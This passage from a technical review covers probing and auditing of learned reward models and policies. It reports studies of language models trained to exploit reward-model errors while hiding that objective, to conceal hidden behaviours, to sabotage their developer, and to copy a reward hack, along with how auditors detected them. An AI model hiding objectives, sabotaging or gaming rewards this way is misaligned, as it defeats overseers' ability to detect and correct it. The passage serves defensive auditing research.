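The large nonlinear probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its slightly better accuracy is not evidence of how ELMo stores grammar. Small hidden layers, less training data and weight decay could all make nonlinear probes more selective. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, did not do so consistently.

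Researchers can adapt the idea to numbers. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets at random, refits the probe, and reports

1 − (error on the real targets) / (error on the shuffled targets).

Training a probe on random labels measures memorisation only if the same items appear in both the training and test data, as words do in language data. For a robot, one could give each scene a random number and test whether the probe predicts that number from new frames of the same scene.

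Another kind of control checks for confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which of a language model's intermediate states lead to a correct answer when patched in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. The study therefore also shuffled labels among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes in the main analysis beat the resulting controls. In robot clips, distance usually falls over time, so shuffling distances among frames from the same time step would similarly show how well a probe can do by reading only the time.

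*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.48% on a control task's random labels, and questioned the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for such a score. The representation may also contribute, because the random label depends on the word's identity, which the representation contains. A comparison with an untrained network is therefore useful alongside the control task.

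### When every representation passes

In mazes, a probe may be unable to distinguish any of the representations under test. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* tested how well different goal representations encode the number of steps between a state and a goal. On one large maze, a nonlinear probe scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether it received the goal's raw coordinates, a fixed random projection of them, or features learned for the purpose. In a fixed maze, the goal's identity determines its position and therefore its distance from everywhere else. The probe can learn the maze's geometry during training, so it needs the representation only to identify the goal.

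To avoid fitting anything, the researchers used a readout with a fixed formula. They chose landmark positions a_i and represented the goal g by a list whose entry φ_i(g) should be the distance from landmark i. The readout estimates the distance from state s as

min over i of [ d(a_i, s) + φ_i(g) ],

the length of the shortest route through a landmark. With exact distances and a landmark in every cell, it reproduced the true distances to within a millionth of a step, which confirmed that the readout itself worked. A table of random numbers gave estimates with a rank correlation of only 0.004 with the truth. But the formula assumes a particular format, so it would also fail on a representation that encoded distance perfectly in some other way.

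Even correctly encoded distances made little difference to behaviour. With one of the two learning algorithms, agents reached 30.0% of goals in that maze with exact distances, 32.2% with learned features and 31.9% with random numbers that only identified the goal. The differences were well within the variation between training runs.

As a probe becomes more flexible, its success means less and its failure means more. A large nonlinear probe that fails despite ample data is decent evidence that the layer lacks the quantity being probed for. It isn't proof, because Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks that stored a whole sequence, yet an ordinary nonlinear probe found almost nothing in them.

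A researcher can also limit the flexible part of a probe to a specific hypothesis. Lee and colleagues describe a structural probe for grammar, which learns a linear map of word activations so that distances between the mapped words match their distances in the sentence's syntax tree. For a robot, one could fit linear probes for the positions of the gripper and the cup, then compute the distance between them with the usual formula. This method works on the raw coordinates of the square and gives the probe little capacity to memorise.

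### Removing what a probe found

To test whether a network uses what a working probe reads, Elazar and colleagues remove the property and measure the damage, a method they call amnesic probing. They fit a linear classifier and remove the directions it uses from every activation. For a single direction u, this null-space projection is

h′ = h − u (u · h) / |u|²,

which makes u · h′ zero. As in the MolmoBot study, they repeat this with new classifiers, here until none does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

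The table shows four of the properties tested on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. The results are for BERT's last layer on unmasked text.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
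| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could identify the ends of phrases well, but removing that information did not harm BERT's performance. The result for grammatical relations is much less clear, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions destroys most of the activation whichever directions are chosen. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the resulting standard, which is that a removal must erase the property completely and leave everything else intact.

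Amnesic probing cannot help after a failed search, because it needs a probe that works. On the layer that holds x and y, no linear probe for distance beats guessing, so the procedure would remove nothing and find no effect, even if the score depended entirely on the distance. Removal can also fail to last. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy, because those layers had made the information linearly readable again.

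Editing activations along the fitted direction may also work poorly. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that unregularized probes can read a quantity accurately even when interventions along their directions fail. Suppose an activation is (z + c, 0.01c), where z is the quantity, c is unrelated, and later layers read only the first entry. The probe (1, −100) recovers z exactly. But the smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 changes the first entry by only 0.0001, which barely affects later layers. The paper recommends choosing the penalty on the probe's weights by how well interventions work.

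Interventions on probe directions and on whole activations also give different results in networks that solve mazes. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a network with two internal states. Linear probes could read information about the path from both states, but removing the probes' directions did little more harm than random controls. Copying a whole state from another run transferred the intermediate path, with a stronger effect for one of the two states.

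### Nonlinear maps that match almost any algorithm

Causal tests can also look for variables that are encoded nonlinearly. A researcher proposes an algorithm with an internal variable, such as distance, and trains an invertible map φ from activations to new coordinates, some of which stand for that variable. The test applies φ to the activations from two inputs, swaps the variable's coordinates between them, maps the result back with the inverse of φ, and runs the rest of the network. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the map counts as a match between the algorithm and the network.

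*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that with no restriction on φ, such a match exists between any network and any algorithm that satisfy five conditions. The conditions are that the set of inputs is countable, different inputs always produce different activations, every layer can produce every output, the network has enough units to mirror the algorithm's steps, and the network performs the task correctly. Roughly, an activation then identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would answer and return an activation that produces that answer.

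They also trained such maps on language models, using the task of completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. Nonlinear maps matched the proposed algorithm with 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model.

The perfect matches depended on names seen in training. The nonlinear map's accuracy dropped sharply when the test sentences used new names. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalization should be central to such tests, and they advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear codes. For distance, this suggests fitting the map on some rooms and objects and testing it on others.

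Restricting φ to linear maps doesn't entirely remove the risk of a spurious match. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they behave like the variable under test. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Such a match doesn't show that the network lacks the real variable, since it might store that variable nonlinearly.

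### An order for the tests

The order below starts with faults that would make every later test unreliable. Related variables come before nonlinear codes because a nonlinear probe for disc colour would work in either case, so it could not distinguish them.

| Explanation for the failure | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little or too narrow data | Refit with half the data; add an artificial copy of the quantity to the activations | Accuracy on new inputs is still rising with more data, or the probe misses the artificial copy |
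| Wrong layer or token | Patch whole activations between inputs that differ only in the quantity | The score moves at a place the probes did not cover |
| Wrong variable | Fit linear probes for related quantities, and separate probes for each context | A related quantity is readable, or the separate probes work but have different directions |
| Nonlinear code | Fit a small nonlinear or fixed-formula readout, and compare it with control tasks and an untrained network | It works on new contexts in the trained network, but the controls do poorly |
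| Quantity computed only in part | Break down the probe's errors by situation and test whether the score responds in each | The probe works, and the score responds, in only some situations |
| Quantity absent | Look for inputs with different values but the same activation; vary the quantity alone | The activations don't separate the values, and the score doesn't respond |

Othello also illustrates partial computation. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network increasingly often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, or never computed the board entirely correctly. Simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves when few squares are empty. But editing the network's representation of the board in late positions changed the predicted moves as expected, with 0.11 errors on average compared with 1.99 without the edit. A reward model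 might similarly compute distance only when the gripper is near the cup, and use a cruder rule elsewhere.

The hardest explanation to establish for a failed probe is that the quantity is absent from the activations. Different text inputs probably always produce different activations, so the quantity is probably recoverable in principle, and it is more practical to test whether training made it easier to read than it is in an untrained network. The reward model's score gives more direct evidence of whether the model uses the quantity. If the score stays the same when only the distance changes, across many scenes and starting distances, the model doesn't use distance in those scenes, even if its activations encode it.

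### How far one failure should move a belief

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a reward model uses distance. A search with linear probes would succeed 70% of the time if it does, and 40% of the time if it does not, since a model can inherit a readable distance from its backbone without using it. These numbers are illustrative. If the search fails, Bayes' rule gives

P(uses distance | failure) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.43.

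The failure is evidence against use, but only weak evidence. Now suppose that tests on models known to use distance, which are called positive controls, have led the researcher to improve the search until it succeeds on 95% of such models. A failure then lowers the probability to

(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.11.

Negative controls, which are models known not to use distance, estimate the other rate. The next table shows how each rate affects the conclusion.

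| Success rate if distance is used | Success rate if it is not | Probability of use after success | Probability of use after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 95% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.93 | 0.08 |

Raising a probe's detection rate mainly makes its failures more informative, so someone who wants to argue from a failed probe needs positive controls most. Lowering the rate of misleading successes mainly helps when arguing from a success.

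Failures at several layers are not independent evidence, because they can share a cause. If the model stores distance on a circle at every layer, probes at ten layers all fail for the same reason, and the tenth failure adds almost nothing to the first. Treating the ten failures as independent, each at the original rates, would lower the probability from 0.6 to about 0.0015. The researcher should instead estimate how often the entire search fails on a control model and apply Bayes' rule once.

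### A model known to use distance

A positive control for a robot reward model could start from the same backbone and the same kind of clips. The researcher uses the simulator to compute each clip's final distance, d, generates comparisons using −d as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, and trains a reward model on them. Before probing, the researcher must confirm that the score follows distance when clutter, lighting, camera angle and elapsed time vary independently of it. Otherwise the control may have learned a shortcut, and a failed probe on it would be a true negative. The researcher then runs the same search on the control as on the original model, with the same layers, tokens, amount of data and penalty.

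One can also build the control by hand, for example by decoding the positions of the gripper and the cup, computing the distance between them and writing it into the activations that lead to the score. This guarantees that the model uses distance, but the search may find it too easily because the designer chose the encoding. The control is therefore useful for catching programming errors, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the search would find an encoding that training produced.

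A matching negative control uses the same clips but labels that don't depend on distance. Baldwin's Othello work shows why a high probe score needs a control. He trained a network on generated games in which each player favoured one of the four corners, and linear probes identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. They still reached 93% on a network not trained on such games, because the position of the discs reveals the preference. The high score alone was therefore poor evidence that the first network represented the preference, and his attempts to change its behaviour using the probe's direction had mixed success.

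Estimating a detection rate takes many controls. If the search succeeds on 19 of 20 control models, the estimate is 95%, but a standard 95% confidence interval extends down to about 75%. At a 75% detection rate, a failed search lowers the probability of use only to 0.38. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95% would take 59 successes in a row. Running that many controls is practical with small models, but they may store distance differently from a large one.

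The controls also need to resemble the original model's task. A network trained only on distance is likely to give it a prominent direction near the output, whereas a model trained on human choices has to combine distance with smoothness, safety and whatever else annotators noticed. Better controls would mix distance with several such criteria and vary the weight on distance. If the search finds distance only when distance dominates the labels, the 95% rate doesn't apply to a model in which it is one of many criteria.

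## Auditing a learned objective when the expected encoding is missing

An auditor of a reward model wants to know what the score depends on, and whether that will change when a policy produces behaviour unlike the training clips. Finding a direction that represents distance would help answer both questions, but an auditor who can't find one can still investigate them in many other ways.

### Which claims need a linear encoding

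| Claim | Evidence required | Linear encoding needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The score falls with distance in these scenes | Scores for clips that differ only in distance | No |
| The score ignores clutter | Scores for clips that differ only in clutter | No |
| The score will fall with distance in new scenes | Tests in varied scenes, ideally with an account of how the model computes the score | No, although a stable one would make the account simpler |
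| An overseer can follow the model's own estimate of distance during training | A readout that works on new behaviour | No, the readout can be nonlinear |
| Moving activations along one direction changes the distance and nothing else | Edits that change the score as expected and leave other readings alone | Yes, and a clean one |

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues say a language model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, including ones absent from training. This behavioural definition doesn't require any internal representation of the objective. But no finite set of tests covers every new setting, and they point out that a model could show the same behaviours for different reasons. Those reasons matter because they predict what the model will do next, and internal evidence might help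 identify them.

### How worried an auditor should be

A missing encoding can be a warning, but an unreliable one. An overseer who can't read distance can't see when the score stops depending on it, which is an argument for putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the model. Suspicion would have been right in Michaud and colleagues' grid, where the network had replaced position with a shortcut. But the same test would wrongly flag a sound model that stores distance on a curve, and it would miss a planning cost like the one in TwoRoom, where position was readable but barely affected the result. Developers who relied on it might choose a reward model because it is readable, even if a less readable one is correct.

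A failed search without controls justifies a day of further tests, but not rejecting the model. It is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use distance, as the previous section showed, and others would ignore it for that reason. But someone may have to decide whether to use the model before good controls exist.

Sceptics of interpretability think internal evidence is worth having only where it beats behavioural tests. Scoring more clips takes little effort, and the results are easy to understand. But tests can miss a great deal, as when Puri and Prakash reversed a reward model's preferences and barely moved its benchmark score. Barez and colleagues also cite language models with planted deceptive behaviour that standard tests miss but other researchers detected from activations.

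The sceptics' standard is the most useful of these because researchers can measure it by giving auditors the same task with and without tools for inspecting the model's internals and comparing the results.

### A model trained to exploit reward-model errors

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such a comparison as a game. One group trained a language model with the concealed objective of behaving in whatever way reward models supposedly rate highly, even if users would not want it. Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model.

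The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They continued the model's pretraining on synthetic documents describing all 52. Then they used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal its objective. The other five appeared only in the documents.

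After this second stage, the model exploited the five held-out errors much more often than before. It also exploited new errors described in its prompt. These results suggest that it had learned a general objective as well as 47 separate habits.

To succeed, a team had to trace the behaviour to the invented errors and list more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Hours | Total researcher-hours |
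|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | An autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then an autoencoder feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data | Prefilled answers, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | None found | Over 14 | Over 70 |

In a prefilled answer, the auditor writes the opening words and the model continues. Team 3 never used the weights, so the clearest difference between the successful teams and Team 4 was access to training data. The synthetic documents made up only 0.01% of the 4.5 million sequences the teams received, but they contained explicit statements of the secret.

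Sparse autoencoders produced the fastest solution. A researcher on Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected almost 200 of the most active features before finding one for reward-model errors. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and a synthetic document ranked 20th. The search used a small separate model, not the audited one. Team 1's feature may therefore have responded just to the topic of AI behaviour, rather than revealing hidden knowledge in the model's activations.

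The autoencoder did have an advantage when the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with needless chocolate, where semantic search usually failed. Two features for reward-model errors were also active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, whatever the user had asked. However, the researchers already knew the answer when they made these comparisons. When they strengthened or weakened such features, the size of the effect usually made sense, but its sign was often the opposite of what they expected.

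The autoencoder supplied candidate directions, so no team had to guess in advance how the model encoded its objective. This helps an auditor who would otherwise have probed for the wrong variable, but much less so if the model does not encode its objective as a direction.

### Audits by AI agents

People who know the answer can't play the game again, so later studies use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* applied this approach to the model from the game. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a copy of that model for others to study.

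In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An agent questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses at the behaviour. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. In the three best set-ups, where a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent, it succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0%.

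Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training. In one case, sparse autoencoders helped the agent identify a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, but with two of the prompting tools the agent identified it in 15.

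The agent often failed to use correct internal evidence. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to test cases. The autoencoder flagged features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may make better use of such evidence.

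These results favour behavioural tools, but part of the advantage comes from having the model describe itself in text, which a reward model that outputs one number can't do. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model describes its bias in text and how often an audit without internal tools succeeds.

*Pando* (2026) tested this factor by training language models to follow known decision rules and varying whether they explained their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. Gradient-based attribution helped when explanations were false or missing, and a scalar reward model gives no explanations. But the auditing agents in *Pando* saw only ten of each model's decisions. Someone auditing a reward model can score thousands of clips, so internal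 methods may add less.

The researchers planted all these behaviours through narrow fine-tuning. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with ones that arise naturally.

Planted behaviours can also serve as controls for a whole audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. That is encouraging, but an audit that detects 37% of saboteurs would catch all three about 5% of the time. The saboteurs also had not been trained in concealment.

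### When reading the output is enough

Probes add least when someone can easily check the answer. In one small experiment, a researcher trained a language model with half a billion parameters to do arithmetic, using a program that rewarded correct answers but had a deliberate bug: it also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found the bug on its own, so the researcher put that wrong result in the prompt as a hint and included an example that copied it. Within about five training steps, the model copied the hint every time, and its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

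A linear probe on the activations separated copied answers from honest ones with a score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With shuffled labels, the score was 0.54, so the probe had found a real difference. But comparing the answer with the hint detected every copy, and the size of the answer alone scored 0.98. The probe scored only 0.565 before the model began to answer, when a warning would have been most useful.

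The researcher then changed the program to require visible working, hoping the model would learn to disguise the copying, but it learned to do the arithmetic instead. The experiment therefore never tested a probe on a hack that was hard to see in the output, where a probe would be most useful. For a robot in a simulator, the auditor can also easily compare the score with the true distance.

### A goal that sits in the policy

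Even a correct reward can produce a policy with the wrong goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that moves a simulated mouse through mazes. During training, the network earned 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner, behavior that an audit of the reward alone would not have revealed.

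Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze. By looking at plots, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose positive values marked the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze and checked the most likely move at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

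A linear probe can recover some quantities from such a map but not others. Suppose a channel holds a 1 at the cheese's cell and 0 everywhere else. The probe can read the cheese's horizontal position by weighting each cell by its column number. If a second channel marks the mouse in the same way, no weighted sum of the two maps gives the distance between mouse and cheese, because the sum adds one number for the cheese's cell to another for the mouse's, and the distance depends on both cells together. A researcher who probed this layer only for distance could miss a goal that is obvious in a plot of the channels.

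Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding place, but control was incomplete. Mini and colleagues measured control by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to a target square. On 13 × 13 mazes, this measure averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. It was higher still when they moved the cheese, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways they did not find.

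Putting cheese in a maze changes the network's activations. Subtracting this change lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03, but adding it had almost no effect, so it doesn't work like a dial for the strength of the goal. Subtracting it may simply stop information about the cheese from reaching later layers.

The mouse's choices also seemed to depend on the straight-line distance to the cheese, measured through the walls. Given the reward, an ideal policy would consider the number of steps instead. In about 5,200 mazes with a fork, the mouse was less likely to choose the cheese when the straight-line distance was greater, even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps.

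The number of steps and the straight-line distance have a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate. A regression that used both, plus the cheese's distance from the corner, predicted 82.4% of choices. Removing the straight-line distance lowered this to 81.7%, and removing the number of steps instead lowered it to 81.9%. Mini and colleagues are confident that the number of steps matters and more cautious about the straight-line distance. Across 13 networks trained with different cheese areas, a greater straight-line distance made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese in nine, had no effect in three and made it more likely in one.

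### Pairs of trajectories

The finding about straight-line distance came from recorded behaviour and required no knowledge of the network's encoding. Auditors can study a reward model in the same way, and they can also choose its inputs. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) show the user two trajectories that start in the same state but contain different actions, along with the average reward for each. In their illustration, a car that drives straight gets 4 and a car that swerves gets 2, which suggests that the reward function penalises swerving.

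Most random pairs are not very informative, so a search algorithm chooses pairs by a weighted sum of six criteria. The two trajectories should be similar but have very different rewards, and each pair should be unlike those already shown. The choice of action should matter in the starting state. The alternative should be something a trained policy might do, and both trajectories should be short.

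Wehner and colleagues tested this on a reward function learned from demonstrations in a grid world where an agent rescues people from a burning building. As a stand-in for the human user, they trained a neural network on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-made features such as the average distance from an object, and then used it to predict the rewards of new trajectories. The predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so they captured no more than 36% of the variance. Random pairs gave much worse results. The study covered a single learned reward and did not test whether people would benefit.

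A pair of trajectories can also suggest the wrong explanation. Suppose reward model A scores a clip's final frame as −d, where d is the distance from the gripper to the cup in centimetres. Reward model B scores it as 10h − 10, where h is the share of the cup that the gripper hides from the camera. In the training clips, h equals 1 − d/10, so the two models always agree on them. If the gripper ends 2 cm from the cup in one of these trajectories and 5 cm away in the other, both models give −2 and −5. Most people would conclude that the score depends on distance, which is false for model B.

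### Sweeping one quantity at a time

A controlled sweep can distinguish the two models. The auditor uses a simulator to vary one quantity while holding the others fixed, and records the score.

| Final frame | d | h | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual camera, gripper near | 2 | 0.8 | −2 | −2 |
| Usual camera, gripper far | 5 | 0.5 | −5 | −5 |
| Side camera, gripper near | 2 | 0 | −2 | −10 |
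| Side camera, gripper far | 5 | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| Gripper held between camera and cup | 5 | 0.8 | −5 | −2 |

From the side, the gripper hides none of the cup. Model A still responds to distance, but model B gives the same score at 2 cm and 5 cm. The last row shows how a policy could exploit model B by holding the gripper in front of the camera instead of moving it to the cup. The test works whether the model stores distance along a line, on a curve or in two separate codes.

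The auditor should sweep the full range of distances in small steps, because a score can level off or reverse far from the goal, as the embedding distance did in TwoRoom. Repeating the sweep in many scenes is also useful, since the effect of distance may depend on clutter or lighting. Testing every combination of values soon becomes impractical. With ten quantities at five values each, separate sweeps take 50 clips per scene, but testing every combination takes almost 10 million.

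Sweeps also test only the quantities that somebody thought to vary. A search like that of Wehner and colleagues could suggest others if it looked for pairs of clips that end at the same distance but get very different scores. Internal evidence can also suggest what to vary. For example, if an autoencoder feature responds to how much of the cup is visible, the auditor has a reason to sweep visibility next, even if nobody can find a direction for distance.

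Researchers can use planted flaws to test such audits too. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a blinded design in which an AI auditor sends inputs to a medical prediction model and sees only the numbers it returns, while a software layer hidden from the auditor adds the flaw. A reward model also turns inputs into a number, so the design should transfer easily.

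### Reporting a failed search

A carelessly worded null result can create false confidence. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and announces that it found no circuit for deception, when the circuit is in the other 70%. The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, because a mechanism missing from the autoencoder's reconstruction may still exist in the model. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to state how much of the model they examined and with what tools, and to limit their claims accordingly.

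Failed probes support a narrower conclusion than "the reward model does not represent distance." An auditor could instead write, "We fitted linear probes to 50,000 clips at every fourth layer and the last 20 tokens. None predicted distance on new clips with an R² above 0.2. The same search succeeded on 19 of 20 control models." If the reward model's score also fell steadily as distance increased in every scene where the auditor varied it, the report should include that next to the null result.

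## Correcting a reward model, or building one that can be read

An auditor can report that a reward model favours long answers without knowing where the model represents length. To correct this by editing the model's internals, a developer needs to find something they can change that alters the score as intended and affects little else. A clean linear encoding of length would provide that. Without one, developers can still retrain the model or build a new one that computes its score from named parts.

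### Removing one direction

Null-space projection, which Elazar and colleagues used to test what a language model relies on, can also serve as a repair. For a direction v of length 1, the projection simplifies to

h′ = h − (v · h)v.

At the last layer, just before the reward head, the effect on the score is easy to work out:

r′ = w · h′ + b = r − (w · v)(v · h).

The corrected score is the original score minus a fixed multiple of a linear probe's output. If the probe's direction v is orthogonal to the reward head's weight vector w, that multiple is zero and the score doesn't change.

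Suppose the last activation is (c, l), where c is an answer's correctness on a graded scale and l is its length, and the score is c + l. To find the direction for length, a developer subtracts the average activation of short answers from that of long ones. If the long answers are 4 units longer and also happen to be 3 units more correct, the difference is (3, 4), so v = (0.6, 0.8). The projection then gives

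r′ = c + l − 1.4(0.6c + 0.8l) = 0.16c − 0.12l.

The weight on correctness has fallen by 84%, and length now lowers the score instead of raising it. If each long answer had been exactly as correct as its short counterpart, v would have been (0, 1) and the corrected score would have been c.

Matched pairs don't solve the problem if the network's own directions overlap. Suppose one unit of correctness moves the activation by (1, 0), one unit of length moves it by (0.6, 0.8), and w = (1, 0.5). The score is again c + l, but removing the true length direction reduces it to 0.4c. Suppose the score also gives 0.5 for politeness, whose direction is at right angles to both. A polite wrong answer now beats a blunt correct one of the same length by 0.5 to 0.4. Such overlap is realistic, since the directions Nadaf derived for correctness and verbosity in a Skywork model also overlapped.

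### Biases that projection reduced

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests last-layer projection on five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one is from the research institute AllenAI, and the oldest is built on DeBERTa, an earlier kind of language model.

To test the effect of length, they compared correct solutions to school mathematics problems with wordier rewrites of them that were also correct. They measured how often each model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477.

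| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before and after projection | Verbose correct solution, before and after projection |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |

DeBERTa reached 83.7% because it favored longer solutions. It was at chance on concise solutions, and after projection it was close to chance on both concise and wordy ones. The four newer models had the opposite fault. They often scored a wrong solution above a wordy correct one, and projection clearly reduced this in three of them.

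But projection subtracts the same multiple of the length reading in every context. On RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores had correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 with length, and projection slightly increased them. Longer answers may be better on this benchmark. If they aren't, projecting out a single direction can't remove both a penalty on length in mathematics and a bonus for it elsewhere.

Projection worked well for uncertainty. Without projection, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points; with it, no model lost more than 2 points on average. However, projection also removed part of a preference worth keeping, which is for directness when the answer is right. On mathematics questions that they judged correctly, the four newer models had almost always preferred a direct correct answer to a hedged one, but after projection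 they did so only 60% to 74% of the time.

A weaker projection sometimes works better. When Fein and colleagues removed directions for stated confidence, they subtracted α(v · h)v and varied the strength α. They measured the correlation between how strongly a reward model favoured confident wording on a question and whether it had answered that question correctly. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, full projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. In the Skywork Llama model, full projection cut it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half strength left it at 0.35. Choosing α therefore requires test questions with known answers.

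Results for position bias, a preference for answers at a certain place in a list, were mixed. On mathematics questions, the spread in accuracy across four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points in DeBERTa but didn't fall in the Skywork Llama model.

### Agreement with a user who is wrong

Projection failed for sycophancy, which Fein and colleagues measured as agreement with a user's suggested answer. The reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise judged correctly. On one set of questions, removing the direction that separates agreement from disagreement reduced the Skywork Qwen 8B model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had got wrong, correct suggestions then led it to the right answer 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%.

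This happens because the formula subtracts the same amount from any two answers with the same reading along v, so the projection can't distinguish agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. Linear classifiers barely separated these two cases in most of the models, with scores of 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement itself may lie along a single direction, but the repair lacks a linear signal for whether the user is right.

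Fein and colleagues also found that scores depend weakly on how closely a response resembles the writing of particular language models. They argue that a linear projection can't fix this because style is entangled with content. Their classifier test gives this argument less support, because removing one direction lowered the classifier's score from 0.85 to 0.53 in the smallest Skywork model. Elsewhere they take this pattern as a sign that one direction captures a bias.

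### When one bias replaces another

Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before these repairs and 69.3% to 70.1% after the projections for length, position and uncertainty were applied separately. The statistical test was designed only to rule out losses of 5 points or more. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, the length projection raised mean accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all the gain came from DeBERTa.

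Benchmark accuracy can't show what a policy will do after training on the repaired score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with the Skywork Llama reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from its score for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, while its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. The experiment didn't test a projection, but a projection could have a similar effect because it also subtracts a reading of length from the score.

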